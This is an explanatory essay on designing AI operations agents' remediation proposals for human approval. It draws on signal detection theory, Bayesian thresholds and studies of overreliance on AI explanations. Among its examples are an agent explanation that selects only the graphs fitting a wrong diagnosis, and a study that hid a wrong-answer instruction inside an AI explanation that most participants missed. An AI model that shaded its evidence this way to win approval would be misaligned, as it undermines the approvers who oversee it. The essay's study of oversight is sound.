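# What an AI agent's remediation proposal should show a human approver

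## The approval decision and how to score it

An AI operations agent is a program that uses a language model to investigate faults in running computer systems and to suggest or carry out repairs. Companies that run large online services have begun to use these agents alongside their operations engineers. Often the agent is not allowed to change the live system on its own. It submits a remediation proposal, which is one specific change intended to end an outage, and a human approver accepts or rejects it. Some products show the approver almost nothing besides the change itself, while others add graphs, a list of affected services, a forecast, a confidence figure or a paragraph of reasoning. Any of these additions could help the approver catch a bad fix, but it could also just make the fix look better.

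### From the alert to the Approve button

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, define an incident as a period in which a service misses an operational objective, such as 99.9% of payments going through, or is at credible risk of missing one. Monitoring software usually detects the problem first and sends an alert that pages the on-call engineer, the person whose turn it is to respond at any hour. Large companies often call these people site reliability engineers.

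Without an agent, the engineer typically works through a troubleshooting guide that colleagues wrote for that kind of incident. *StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a real guide for drops in a service's availability. The engineer first looks for the most common error in the logs, which means filling 11 parameters into a 51-line database query. If the error is familiar, the search stops there. If not, the engineer checks whether someone recently changed the file that raised the error. If so, the guide recommends undoing the release. Otherwise, the engineer compares the service's availability with that of a service it depends on, and passes the ticket to that service's team if both have fallen together. The last branch reaches no conclusion and calls for more investigation.

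An agent does much the same work faster. AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent* describes an agent that starts when an incident comes in, reads metrics, logs, request traces, code changes and deployment history, and produces a root cause and a plan to mitigate the problem. Zhao and colleagues consider such a program an agent because it chooses what to look at next based on what it has already found, whereas older tools ran every incident through the same fixed steps.

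What the agent does after the diagnosis depends on how much authority the company has given it. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two settings for Azure SRE Agent. In Autonomous mode, the agent acts and reports afterwards. In Review mode, it posts the proposed action with Approve and Deny buttons. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* gives an example that begins with a high-memory alert at 3:47 a.m. The agent finds memory at 94% and climbing, with no recent deployments. It retrieves a record of an earlier incident that a restart fixed, and recommends a restart. The engineer approves, memory falls to 42%, and the incident closes, as one would expect in a vendor's own example.

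*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes Google's five levels of automation, from manual work to full autonomy. Google's agent, AI Operator, handles some minor incidents alone, but an engineer must accept its proposals for critical operations. After any repair, the agent waits a set time and investigates again if the alert has not cleared. A separate control layer checks each action before it runs, and sends the action to a human when its risk score is high or the production system looks abnormal. Engineers under such a scheme therefore see a disproportionate share of the agent's risky proposals.

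Published research lags behind the use of this arrangement. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and sorted them by what each one did when its developers evaluated it. Fourteen only gave advice, six investigated but could not change anything, and two made changes by themselves within fixed limits. None was at the level between investigating and acting alone, where a person authorises each change with an Approve button.

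### One proposal and five additions

Suppose that an online shop's checkout errors jump from under 1% to 12% at two in the afternoon. The checkout service reaches its database through a connection proxy, a program that keeps a fixed number of connections open and lends them out to requests. When every connection is on loan, new requests wait and then fail. The agent concludes that this has happened, and posts a bare proposal:

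> Checkout errors are elevated. Cause: database connections exhausted. Proposed action: restart the connection proxy. [Approve] [Deny]

A proposal is right if the approver should approve it given the true state of the system. Whether this one is right depends on why the connections ran out. If a fault in the proxy has left finished connections marked as busy, a restart frees them and checkout recovers within a minute or so. If a new release has introduced a slow query that holds each connection for minutes, a restart cuts off payments in progress, and the connections run out again as soon as shoppers retry. The approver sees the same alert, wording and button in both cases.

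Here is what each of the five additions might look like when it appears under the bare proposal.

| Addition | What the approver also sees |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Connections in use: 500 of 500 since 14:02. Log: "timed out waiting for connection", 1,840 times in ten minutes. Last checkout release: 13:55. Longest-running query: 9 minutes. Each line links to its source. |
| Blast radius | Checkout, refunds and gift cards share this proxy. About 300 payments in progress will lose their connection. If the proxy fails to start again, all three services stop. |
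| Predicted effects | All 500 connections will close. The proxy will be unavailable for about 20 seconds. Checkout errors should fall below 1% within two minutes. |
| Stated confidence | Confidence that this action is right: 85%. |
| Written explanation | Checkout cannot reach the database because the proxy has not released finished connections. A restart will close them and let new requests through. This is the usual remedy for connection exhaustion. |

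The parts of a proposal differ in how much they help an approver catch a wrong diagnosis. The evidence includes a release seven minutes before the trouble and a query that has run for nine minutes, and an engineer who takes the time to follow up on both has a good chance of spotting the slow query. The blast radius, which software has to work out from a map of dependencies, is the same whichever diagnosis is true. It shows how much damage a mistake would do, but not how likely a mistake is. Among the predicted effects, a tool can compute which connections will close, but the prediction about checkout errors holds only if the diagnosis is right. The confidence figure and the explanation come from the same agent that made the diagnosis, and it could give the same 85% and the same confident paragraph if the slow query were the real cause.

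Real products fall at different points on this scale. The sample proposal in Microsoft's *Run modes* is close to bare. It lists high memory use, a restart and a warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. The 3:47 example adds three short lines of evidence. AWS promises to show the exact operation, the resource it will affect and the steps for undoing it. Google asks for much more, at least as a design principle. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want agents to log the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, their reasons and their confidence. They also require every tool an agent can call to support a dry run, which computes what a command would change without changing anything, so that human reviewers can see the likely outcome and blast radius first.

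### Two ways to be wrong

An approver can make two mistakes, rejecting a right proposal or approving a wrong one, and each needs its own score. The hit rate is the share of right proposals that the approver approves. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong proposals that the approver rejects. The other wrong proposals are false approvals, so a correct rejection rate of 60% means a false approval rate of 40%. Researchers who study AI advice call approving a wrong proposal overreliance.

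Take an approver who sees 100 proposals, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. Working from bare proposals, the approver accepts 72 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. The company then adds a written explanation, and on a comparable set of 100 the approver accepts 77 right and 12 wrong. (These figures are invented, to show the arithmetic.)

| | Bare proposal | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
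| Right proposals approved | 72 of 80 | 77 of 80 |
| Wrong proposals approved | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 96% |
| Correct rejection rate | 60% | 40% |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 85% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Approval bias, c | −0.51 | −1.02 |

Accuracy rose from 84 correct decisions (72 + 12) to 85 (77 + 8), but the number of wrong fixes applied to the live system rose by half. A team that tracked only accuracy would miss that increase and keep the explanation.

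The last two rows come from signal detection theory, a set of methods for measuring how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. Each proposal gives the approver some impression of how sound it is, and right proposals give better impressions on average than wrong ones. Plotting the impressions for each kind gives two overlapping bell curves of equal width, with the curve for right proposals centred slightly higher on the scale. The approver approves any proposal whose impression falls above a cut-off. Discrimination is the distance between the two peaks, and approval bias is the position of the cut-off, measured from the midpoint between them.

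To get from percentages to distances one uses the function z. It takes a proportion and returns the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve below it, counted in standard deviations from the centre. Half the curve lies below the centre, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation up, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. The two measures are then:

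d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false approval rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false approval rate)]

A d′ of zero would mean that the approver cannot tell right proposals from wrong ones, and a negative c means that the approver leans towards approving. For the bare proposals, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(40%) is −0.25, which gives a d′ of 1.53 and a c of −0.51. With the explanation, z(96.25%) is 1.78 and z(60%) is 0.25, so d′ is still 1.53 but c has doubled to −1.02. The explanation lowered this approver's cut-off for approving, so more right and wrong proposals were approved, but it did not improve the approver's ability to tell them apart.

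Whether that is bad depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Rejecting a right proposal extends the outage by some minutes while the engineer looks further. Approving a wrong one can lose payments, take down healthy services, and leave the original fault in place. Suppose a wrong approval does ten times as much harm as a wrong rejection. The bare proposals then lead to 8 + (8 × 10) = 88 units of harm and the explained ones to 3 + (12 × 10) = 123, which is 40% more even though the explanation raised accuracy. The explanation prevents 5 wrong rejections but adds 4 wrong approvals, so it increases total harm whenever a wrong approval is more than 1.25 times as harmful as a wrong rejection.

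By the same arithmetic, at a cost ratio of ten, the approver who saw bare proposals would have done better to reject everything, for a total of 80 units instead of 88. This person was already too willing to approve. Under the equal-width model, the best cut-off for someone with a d′ of 1.53 is a c of about +0.6. At that cut-off, the approver would accept only about 57% of the right proposals and 9% of the wrong ones, for a total near 52 units with the same discrimination. Moving the cut-off in the right direction can therefore reduce the total a lot, and showing a blast radius might do that even though it adds no information about the diagnosis.

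### What the usual measures miss

An experiment has produced a result like the invented case. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present among them. Some worked unaided, and others got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without an explanation and cues about its uncertainty. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the threshold did. Compared with unaided participants, c was 0.19 lower among those who saw only the recommendation and 0.34 lower among those who also saw the explanation. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but the same c as everyone else.

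The task in this experiment does not exactly match approving a repair. A hit meant spotting a theme that was there, so c measures readiness to say "yes, there is a theme" rather than readiness to accept the AI's advice. With 290 people spread over five conditions, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest difference in d′. Still, an analysis of accuracy alone would have shown no difference between the designs.

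People do not always lean towards acceptance. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled more than 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. Participants whose first answer conflicted with the AI's switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of only about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, so participants were poor at telling good advice from bad and also too reluctant to switch, given that the AI was right in 77% of cases. However, they had already formed their own answers, which an engineer who wakes to a page and finds a finished proposal usually has not done.

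Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measure whether people rely on AI advice when they should. In 20 studies, participants made an initial decision before they saw the advice, and in 20 the participants were lay people or novices. The most common measure, used in 16 studies, was the accuracy of the final decision. Thirteen studies separately reported overreliance (accepting incorrect advice), and only 8 reported underreliance (rejecting correct advice). A study that reports only one of these two rates cannot show whether an added explanation improved participants' judgement or only made them more or less likely to accept advice in general.

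Accuracy also becomes a more misleading measure of approvers as agents improve. If 95 proposals in 100 are right, an approver who clicks Approve without reading scores 95%, but their correct rejection rate is zero because they approve all five wrong proposals.

Trust ratings are weaker still. They record how people feel about a system, and Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them, regardless of whether either is correct. An engineer who finds the explanations reassuring will probably report more trust in the agent, and the rating would rise in the same way whether the extra proposals they approved were right or wrong.

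The approval rate is no better a guide, though companies have reasons to use it. Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switch the patterns they consistently approve to Autonomous. In the invented case, the explanation raises the approval rate from 80% to 89%, which makes the agent look readier to work alone even though it proposes just as many wrong fixes as before.

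The two separate rates are easy to compute in an experiment, because the designer planted the wrong proposals and knows which they are. They are harder to compute in a live system. Nobody runs a rejected proposal, so nobody learns for certain whether it would have worked. An approved proposal can also appear to work when it hasn't. Zhao and colleagues note that a restart may bring response times down for a while without fixing the underlying fault. In the slow-query version of the checkout outage, errors might dip for a minute after the restart, long enough for someone to record the proposal as right.

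## Why a reason can raise approval without improving judgement

An item in a proposal can help an approver tell right proposals from wrong ones only if it tends to look different in the two cases. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information, makes this precise. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) presents the rule in the form doctors use for test results, which also works for repairs.

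### What an item is worth

The formula uses odds. If 80% of an agent's proposals are right, the odds that the next one is right are 80 to 20, or 4. A new item multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × (share of right proposals that show the item ÷ share of wrong proposals that show it)

If every proposal comes with a fluent explanation, whether the proposal is right or wrong, the ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 4 and the probability stays at 80%. An approver who reads the explanation therefore has no grounds for feeling surer that the proposal is right.

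Now suppose the approver runs a check that 95% of right proposals pass and 30% of wrong ones pass. In the checkout outage, the approver might confirm that no database query has been running for more than a minute. Of 100 proposals, 76 of the 80 right ones pass, and so do 6 of the 20 wrong ones. So 76 of the 82 proposals that pass are right (about 93%), compared with 4 of the 18 that fail (about 22%).

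Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) proved in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation a program derives entirely from the AI's inputs and answer adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. Such a reasoner could have worked out everything in it. Real approvers have not absorbed every log line, so an explanation can still help them by pointing to the line that matters.

### When to approve

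Let p be the probability that a proposal is right, W the cost of applying a wrong fix, and R the cost of rejecting a right one. Approving costs (1 − p)W on average, and rejecting costs pR. Approving is better when (1 − p)W is less than pR, which rearranges to:

approve when p > W / (W + R)

*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) developed this kind of rule for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient. If a wrong fix does ten times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. The bare proposal, at 80%, and the one with the fluent explanation are both below it. The proposal that passed the check, at 93%, is just above it. If both mistakes did equal harm, the threshold would be 50% and the approver should accept all three.

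Few on-call engineers could put figures on W and R. Nixon and colleagues therefore use the formula to calculate what ratio of harms would justify acting at a given probability. A proposal with an 80% chance of being right is worth approving only if a wrong fix does less than four times the harm of a wrong rejection. At 93%, the limit is about thirteen times. An engineer can often judge whether the ratio is above or below such a limit without estimating the ratio itself.

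The blast radius affects the approval threshold. An engineer who thought a failed restart would be three times as bad as a delay may raise that to ten times on learning that refunds and gift cards share the proxy. The threshold then rises from 75% to 91%, so the same 80% proposal should be rejected instead of approved. The rule assumes that the probability and the harms are independent. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) shows that this assumption often fails in medicine. An approver would violate it by treating a large blast radius as a sign of a wrong diagnosis and also raising W, which counts the same danger twice.

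Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, also counts the burden of the check itself. Suppose a wrong approval does ten times as much harm as a wrong rejection, which counts as one unit. Approving only the proposals that pass the check then leads to 4 wrong rejections and 6 wrong approvals per 100, or 64 units of harm, compared with 80 for rejecting everything. The check prevents 0.16 units of harm per proposal, so if a wrong rejection prolongs an outage by ten minutes, the check is worth running only if it takes less than about a minute and a half.

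Pauker and Kassirer showed that a test is worth doing only when the prior probability lies between two thresholds. For this check, at the same cost ratio, the probability that the proposal is right must be between about 76% and 99.3%, even if checking is free. Below that range, a pass would not justify approval, and above it, a failure would not justify rejection. So an engineer who approves without checking is not necessarily careless, depending on how good the agent is and how bad a mistake would be.

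### Why people accept empty reasons

One reason an approver might be swayed by a paragraph with a likelihood ratio of 1 is that checking the proposal takes effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that overreliance is a choice, though perhaps not a conscious one. People can do the task themselves, verify the AI's answer, or accept it with almost no effort. An explanation changes that choice only if it makes verifying much easier. In many earlier experiments, it didn't. For example, reading the AI's explanation of a reading-comprehension answer took about as much effort as reading the passage. The theory predicts that explanations reduce overreliance more when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to follow, and that people check more when a correct answer pays better. The paper's maze experiments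 largely support these predictions.

To verify the sentence "the proxy has not released finished connections", the on-call engineer has to open the proxy's logs and compare them with the database's, which is a good part of the original investigation. The engineer has to do that work immediately, while the harm from an unchecked approval is uncertain and falls mostly on shoppers. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) likewise predicts that people will accept an AI's output unverified when a task demands more time or attention than they have.

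Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In their main example, an AI says that a maze has a way out. The person has to solve the maze to check this, unless the AI draws the path, which takes seconds to trace. By contrast, highlighting the enthusiastic phrases in a film review makes the verdict "positive" look reasonable. The phrases are easy to check, but they don't settle whether the verdict is right, because the review may still end in disappointment. Fok and Weld consider it largely irrelevant whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer, provided that a person can use it to check the answer.

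They also consider a variation in which the question is which of three exits is nearest. A path to the AI's chosen exit is not enough to answer this, and they conjecture that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. Diagnosing an outage similarly requires choosing between rival causes. Graphs that show a full connection pool are consistent with both the faulty proxy and the slow query, so the approver also needs to see evidence that would distinguish the two causes.

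In support, Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, either there was no such gain or showing only the AI's answer and confidence also produced it. However, the studies' outcomes were already known when they made these judgements, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Guo and colleagues also dispute the principle. A record of how often the agent has been right doesn't help the engineer verify tonight's proposal, but a poor record could lead the engineer to rely on private knowledge instead.

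Fluent writing may also raise approval. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that users confuse polished style with reliability, and *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured a similar effect. In one set of experiments, 179 people estimated how likely it was that a language model's answers were correct. Longer explanations made them more confident but did not help them separate right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, participants rated the right one higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, where guessing would give 50%. Using the models' internal probabilities to choose gave about 75% to 78% on similar comparisons, so the explanations failed to convey useful information. Most participants knew little about the subjects, which limits how far the result applies to engineers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations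 Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found the same gap between confidence and accuracy when 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%.

A reason may not even need to be good to raise approval. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "placebic" information: when little is at stake, people notice a missing reason but may be satisfied with an empty one. An approver who has clicked through dozens of harmless restarts may well treat the next one as low-stakes.

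### The explanation inherits the error

Another problem is that an agent's explanation usually depends on the diagnosis it supports. Steyvers and colleagues had the model answer multiple-choice questions, then prompted it again to explain each answer. If the answer was wrong, the second step produced reasons for a wrong answer. Similarly, an operations agent that has blamed the proxy will write a paragraph about the proxy, and it may select the graphs that fit. Its explanation can be coherent, and every fact in it true, without mentioning the slow query.

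*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when people overlook this kind of dependence. The mistake, called correlation neglect, is to treat the AI's advice as separate from evidence that both the person and the AI have used. Suppose the engineer sees a graph showing that all 500 connections are busy, and such a graph is twice as common among right proposals as among wrong ones. The odds that the proposal is right rise from 4 to 8, or 89%, which is still below the 91% threshold. The engineer then reads an explanation that cites the same 500 connections, and counts them again. The odds become 16, or 94%, and the engineer approves without having learned anything new.

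In Amin and colleagues' model, people who double-count information they share with an AI still benefit from its advice if the advice draws mostly on information they lack. With a moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and with a high overlap, using the advice is never their best option. The result is derived mathematically from an assumed habit and was not measured in engineers. It suggests that an approver gains most from information that the agent did not use to reach its diagnosis.

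### When a bad explanation gives the agent away

A reason can also improve judgement, because a wrong diagnosis often rests on a mistaken step that the approver may catch. If the agent writes that nobody has changed the checkout service recently, an engineer who remembers the 13:55 release will spot the mistake immediately. A proposal that showed only a restart button would not have revealed it.

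Suppose an engineer finds a flaw in 40% of the explanations for wrong proposals, and thinks there is one in 5% of those for right proposals. If the engineer starts with an 80% probability that a proposal is right, then by Bayes' rule, finding a flaw lowers it to 33% and finding none raises it to 86%. A novice who never spots a flaw stays at 80%. Guo and colleagues make the same point formally, that someone who knows nothing about the task or the AI's reliability has no basis for judging an explanation. In the literature review *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) expects explanations to help when they reveal a mismatch between the user's reasoning and the AI's. An engineer who has not yet formed a view has no reasoning of their own to compare with the AI's.

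The best evidence for this case is *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). On logic questions from the American law school entrance test, adding the AI's explanation to its answer raised the share of its right answers that people accepted from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of its wrong answers that they corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. A greater readiness to accept the AI's answers could not produce both gains. However, each group had only 20 people, and those who saw explanations still failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

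Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit on visual puzzles. In one experiment, explanations raised people's confidence while accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. The results may differ because a logic question contains all the information readers need to check each step of the argument. Fok and Weld, however, had classed written reasons for logic problems as not allowing verification. Either the explanations that helped with logic questions were easier to check than the earlier ones, or the classification was too strict. Readers' impressions are not enough to decide between these possibilities. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations, yet overreliance did not differ between the groups with and without them.

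### What each account predicts

Applied to the five additions, the accounts give different answers about whether an approver will reject more of the wrong proposals.

| Addition | Effort of checking | Verifiability | Fluency | Inherited error | Expert scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Yes, if checking is quick | Yes, if it separates rival causes | No, if a polished display reassures | Less if the agent chose it | Yes, for those who know the system |
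| Blast radius | Yes, if high stakes prompt checking | No, it does not test the diagnosis | No, if a tidy list reassures | Little affected if a tool computes it | Yes, if it reveals an unsuitable target |
| Predicted effects | Yes, if they are quick to check | Partly: a dry run can test the action, but not the cause | No, precise forecasts reassure | Less for the agent's forecast than for a dry run | Yes, if the forecast is implausible |
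| Stated confidence | No, if a high figure discourages checking | No, there is nothing to verify | No, a confident tone reassures | No, if it stays high when the diagnosis is wrong | No, there is no reasoning to examine |
| Written explanation | Rarely, as checking is slow | Only if it points to a decisive check | No, it raises all approvals | No, it supports the same wrong cause | Yes, if the faulty step is visible |

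Stated confidence is hard to reconcile with Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only when they let people verify the AI's answer. An approver cannot verify an "85%", but the figure would still help if the agent gave lower figures to wrong proposals than to correct ones.

The two scores from signal detection can separate some of these accounts. If fluency explains the effect, an explanation should make c more negative and leave d′ unchanged. If experts catch faulty reasoning, d′ should rise, and more so for engineers who know the system than for the lay participants in most studies of AI advice. If the effort account is right, the same evidence should help when an approver can check it in seconds and do little when checking takes many minutes. If inherited error is the main problem, a forecast from an independent tool should lead to better decisions than the agent's own forecast,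 even when the two look identical on the screen.

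## Experiments with written explanations

Researchers can test an explanation's effect directly by giving two groups the same AI advice, making sure some of it is wrong, and showing the explanation to only one group. They have run many such experiments, mostly with members of the public and doctors. Participants in the experiments below had to choose between accepting and overruling an AI's suggestion, as a human approver does, though none of them were approving a repair to a running system.

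### When the AI is no better than its users

Many early studies found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of them the AI did better alone than when a person made the final decision with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. Anything that makes people defer more to such an AI, even an empty explanation, will raise their accuracy.

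Bansal and colleagues chose questions that the AI answered correctly about as often as an average person. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test. The comparison groups saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a written argument for the logic questions. People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to that gain. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

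In a pilot with beer reviews, some participants saw both the positive and the negative words highlighted, instead of only the words that supported the AI's answer. This made them less inclined to follow the AI when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that it encouraged people to consider the alternative. However, showing both sides did not improve overall accuracy, and neither did a later version that showed the other side only when the AI was unsure.

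In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with hospital clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. According to The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Predictions from an ordinary AI, shown with explanations, raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over working unaided. Predictions from AI models that the researchers had deliberately biased cut accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations reduced that loss by only 2.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

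These explanations were images that marked the parts of an X-ray the model had relied on, so the result bears only indirectly on written reasons. It still casts some doubt on the idea that people can spot a faulty AI from its bad explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the images openly showed the biased models using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians had the training to see that bone density does not indicate pneumonia. A sentence stating that the model had relied on bone density might have been harder to miss than a coloured patch, but the experiment did not include one.

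### Agreeing more with right and wrong advice

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) showed 240 people in Germany and Austria 16 adverts each for second-hand cars, and asked whether the price was reasonable or too high. Every advert came with a verdict from the language model GPT-5.1, and half of the participants also saw a short written reason. As with a remediation proposal, participants saw the AI's answer together with the facts of the case, without first recording their own opinion. The researchers selected adverts so that the verdict was right 75% of the time, judged against the opinion of three car experts.

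Participants who saw reasons followed right verdicts 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for those who did not. They overruled wrong verdicts 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0%, a difference that was not significant. If following a verdict counts as approval and overruling it as rejection, sensitivity (d′) is 0.27 without reasons and 0.35 with them, and the response criterion (c) moves from −0.39 to −0.49. Mishra and colleagues found no reliable difference between the effects of explanations on right and wrong verdicts. The data therefore fit a small general rise in acceptance, though they do not rule out a slight improvement in judgement. Participants in all groups were poor at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The group with the most information scored 66.9%, while someone who followed the AI every time would have scored 75%.

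The explanation was probably worth having for car buyers. It prevented about 3.5 wrong rejections per 100 adverts and, if the small difference on wrong verdicts is real, added about 0.6 wrong acceptances. The same shift among on-call engineers would increase total harm if approving a wrong fix were more than about six times as bad as rejecting a right one.

Mishra and colleagues also gave some participants two extra verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. This made people more likely to follow correct advice (from 69.8% to 74.7%) but less likely to overrule wrong advice (from 41.9% to 35.8%, a significant fall). The effect came entirely from adverts on which the two extra verdicts agreed, where the share of wrong advice that people overruled fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the two verdicts conflicted, people behaved as if they had not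 seen them.

The researchers made the AI right equally often in both cases, so agreement did not indicate a correct answer. Participants may have counted two opinions from one model as independent support, the mistake Amin and colleagues modelled, but Mishra and colleagues caution that their data cannot establish the reason. An operations agent could give the same impression by writing that the logs and the metrics both point to the proxy, when one model has interpreted both.

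The form of an explanation can also matter more than its content. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted which Portuguese university students would drop out. Participants gave an answer, saw the prediction of an AI that was right 73% of the time, and could then change their answer. Some also saw which facts about the student had counted for and against the prediction, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a paragraph of text. When the AI disagreed with them, the odds that they switched were about 6.5 times higher with the text than with no explanation, and about 4.9 times higher with the bar chart. The highlights made no significant difference.

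Participants new to AI who read the text switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished between the two. Participants with experience of AI did better, at 51.1% and 36.9%. But experienced participants who saw the bar chart switched slightly more often towards wrong predictions (59.0%) than towards right ones (53.0%). These are exploratory findings from small subgroups. The text and bar-chart groups also took part in a later round with a different AI, so comparisons with the no-explanation condition are less reliable than comparisons between right and wrong advice within each group.

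In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio after an AI recommended one. A written rationale did not measurably bring their final choices closer to the recommendation. The analysis did not separate good recommendations from bad ones.

### What people look at

Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation, and 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. Carelessness alone does not explain this, since people who decided within seconds were about as accurate as those who took longer. In all of these trials the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, and across the study people spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it agreed with them. People seem to read more closely when a suggestion surprises them, which is little help to an engineer who has not yet formed a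 view of the outage.

Reading the explanation can also take attention away from the case. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tracked the eye movements of 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers who plan shifts. A program suggested six changes to a shift plan, and the participants accepted or declined each one. In one version, every suggestion came with a brief reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing". With reasons on the screen, the median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions and their reasons rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share spent on the schedule fell from 71.2% to 63.5%.

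Participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without, and were about equally confident in both versions. Rollwagen and colleagues think the reasons reduced the need to check the schedule by eye. People may also have checked it less than they should have, since a planner would use the schedule to notice that a change leaves a shift short of staff. The experiment cannot show whether they did, because the researchers did not classify the suggestions as right or wrong. With 16 participants, it was also too small to reveal a modest change in acceptance.

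For an approver, the graphs and logs are the equivalent of the schedule. If a paragraph about the proxy draws attention away from them, the approver may be less likely to notice the query that has been running for nine minutes.

### The favourable results

Written reasoning did raise accuracy among radiologists. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each from a short description and one or two scans. A control group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

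- a short answer with little or no reasoning
- a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a brief justification
- a step-by-step argument for a single diagnosis

The step-by-step group scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group, 7.2 higher than the short-answer group and 9.7 higher than the group that saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists catch the AI's errors, but their figures for right and wrong diagnoses only weakly support this. The step-by-step group followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time, compared with 25.0% or 30.6% for the short-answer group, depending on whether the short answer's brief explanation was correct. The step-by-step group followed right diagnoses 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 81% to 90% for the short-answer group. Its advantage over that group therefore seems to have come mainly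 from accepting more good advice.

GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% of diagnoses right) than when it gave short answers (75%), which could account for much of the 7.2-point gap. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct. It was no longer significant when they kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong in all three formats (94.0% accuracy with the argument, 89.6% with the short answer), though they point out that this check removes cases in which the AI's help made more of a difference. The radiologists may not have examined the reasoning closely, since they followed right diagnoses at least as often when the argument contained errors (94.0%) as when it was sound (90.8%).

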